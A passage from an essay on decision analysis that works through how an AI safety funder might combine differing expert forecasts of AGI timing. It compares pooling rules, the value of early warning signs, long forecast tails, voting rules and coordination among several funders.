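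The funder should decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be to justify switching projects. Under the linear pool, the funder would switch to the quick project when the 5-year expert's weight rises from 33% to 60%, if the other two experts still have equal weights. For that to happen, the evidence must be about three times as likely under the 5-year expert's forecast as under either of the others.

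Suppose an early sign, such as a jump in AI's ability to do research, has an 80% chance of appearing if the 5-year expert is right and a 20% chance otherwise. Watching for it is worth 0.039, about a fifth of the value of knowing for certain which expert is right. If the chances were 70% and 30%, watching would be worth nothing, because the sign would be too weak to change the funding decision.

Signs also have to come early to be useful. If the 80% sign takes a year to appear, the quick project can't finish until year 3, and the value of watching for it falls from 0.039 to 0.003. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a funder who may hear a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives and would then want to spend everything left. An alarm less than two years before AGI would be useless to our funder, because even the quick project takes two years.

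The funder may already have enough evidence to switch. After the mathematics result, the experts' weights were 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Under the linear pool, the quick project is then worth 0.769 and the slow one 0.663. If two years pass without the event, the two are worth almost the same again, because the 5-year expert's weight has fallen. Soon afterwards the slow project is worth more. A funder could therefore pay for the quick project now and consider the slow one when the quick one is finished.

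Small changes of opinion matter less when the budget is divisible. Raising the 5-year expert's weight by 10 percentage points from the original equal weights lowers the slow project's best share from 67% to 61%, but making that adjustment improves the expected value by only about 0.1%. *How important are accurate AI timelines* reports a similar result from a model of how fast an AI safety funder should spend. The model compares a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039), and changing the credence in one of them by less than 10 points brought little or no gain.

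In that model, large forecasting errors substantially reduced the chance of success (discounted for time). If the medium forecast was right, following the schedule designed for the short one cut that chance from 0.172 to 0.127. If the short forecast was right, following the medium schedule cut it from 0.213 to 0.178. The inputs are the writer's guesses, and the short forecast is now old, so the sizes of these losses are only illustrative.

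### When the far tail matters

Neither project's value depends on what happens after year 15, so the late tail, which causes most of the argument over pooling, is almost irrelevant to this grant. If the slow expert's mean wait were 200,000 years instead of 200, the slow project's value under the linear pool would rise only from 1.208 to 1.268, and the geometric pool would still pick the quick project.

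That changes if the slow project's benefits continue until the event. Suppose it builds an institution that takes 15 years to set up and then does 0.05 units of good a year. The three experts value it at 0.01, 0.47 and 9.28. Only the 200-year expert prefers it to the quick project, but its value under the linear pool is 3.25, which is high enough to choose it under that approach too.

About a quarter of that 3.25 comes from the institution's benefits after year 277, where the forecast is only the analyst's fitted curve. If the slow expert's mean wait were 200,000 years, the institution's value would be over 3,000. Under Nordhaus's test, the institution beats the quick project only if the funder counts its benefits beyond about year 67. A funder who doubts that any institution stays useful that long should choose the quick project, whatever they think of the tail.

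### How many experts hold the extreme view

Suppose a large panel contains only 5-year and 200-year experts. The table gives the share that must hold the 200-year view before the original slow project, worth 2.5, becomes the better choice.

| Approach | Share of 200-year experts needed |
|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 5% |
| Linear pool | 29% |
| Median pool | more than 50% |
| Geometric pool | 66% |
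| Maxmin | 100% |

Quantile averaging picks the slow project even when only one expert in ten is a 200-year expert, and maxmin picks the quick project even when nine in ten are. The linear pool can pick the slow project when 200-year experts are a minority, because a 200-year expert thinks choosing the wrong project would lose 1.33, while a 5-year expert thinks it would lose 0.55.

Shea and colleagues' averages worked the same way. Culling animals on infected farms and those exposed to them was the cheapest policy under two of their three models. But under the third, based on the 2001 outbreak, it cost £1,901 million, compared with £1,162 million if animals on neighbouring farms were also culled. The wider cull therefore had the lowest average cost.

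Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022), in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, think this is a weakness of averaging. In their example, one action is best if a number is below 25, and another is best if it is higher. Four models predict 0, 200, 10 and 20. Three of the predictions support the first action, but their average is 57.5, which supports the second. They suggest ranking the actions under each model and combining the rankings with an election rule. When they tried four such rules on models of Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, every rule chose the same action as averaging.

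A vote makes sense if the models' numbers aren't comparable, for example when two teams define "hospitalised cases" differently. Our experts value the projects in the same units, so a vote would ignore useful information about how much better each expert thinks one project is. With two 5-year experts and one 200-year expert, a vote picks the quick project by two to one, while the linear pool picks the slow one by 0.856 to 0.777. If the 200-year expert has a one-third chance of being right, the linear pool's choice is better on average.

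### Several funders

Suppose three funders have equal budgets and each follows a different expert. If they ignore one another, the slow project gets 50% of their combined budget, as it did when each expert controlled a third of one budget.

If the funders adjust to one another's spending, the result changes. The 5-year funder wants only 3% of the total to go to the slow project, so they put everything into the quick one. The 200-year funder wants 85% to go to the slow project, so they put everything into it. These contributions offset each other, and the 20-year funder can bring the slow project's share to the 63% they want. The middle funder decides the outcome, even though the other two have spent two-thirds of the money. The result happens to be close to the linear pool's 67%, but a different middle funder would have changed it substantially.

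A small funder should also aim for the right split of the total rather than of their own budget. Suppose someone who accepts the linear pool controls a tenth of the money, and the other funders have split theirs evenly between the projects. Putting the whole tenth into the slow project raises its share only to 55%, still below the target of 67%, so they should not divide it 67 to 33.

### Questions to answer before choosing a rule

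- Would any of the experts choose a different grant? If not, the funder can make the grant without pooling anything.
- Why do the experts disagree? The linear pool suits rival models, one of which is right, and quantile averaging suits noisy estimates of the same curve. If the experts hold separate evidence, they should share it and forecast again.
- Which dates affect the grant's value, and did the experts give probabilities near those dates? If the value depends on later dates, the funder should try several curves and several limits on how long the benefits last.
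- How uncertain is the payoff? If it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 times the alternative's, a better estimate may help more than a better pooling rule.
- Do the experts also disagree about how much good the grant would do at each date? If so, the funder should average their valuations of the grant instead of their probabilities.
- Can the funder move the money later, and what evidence could arrive soon enough to justify moving it?
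- What are other funders already paying for, and would they change their spending in response?
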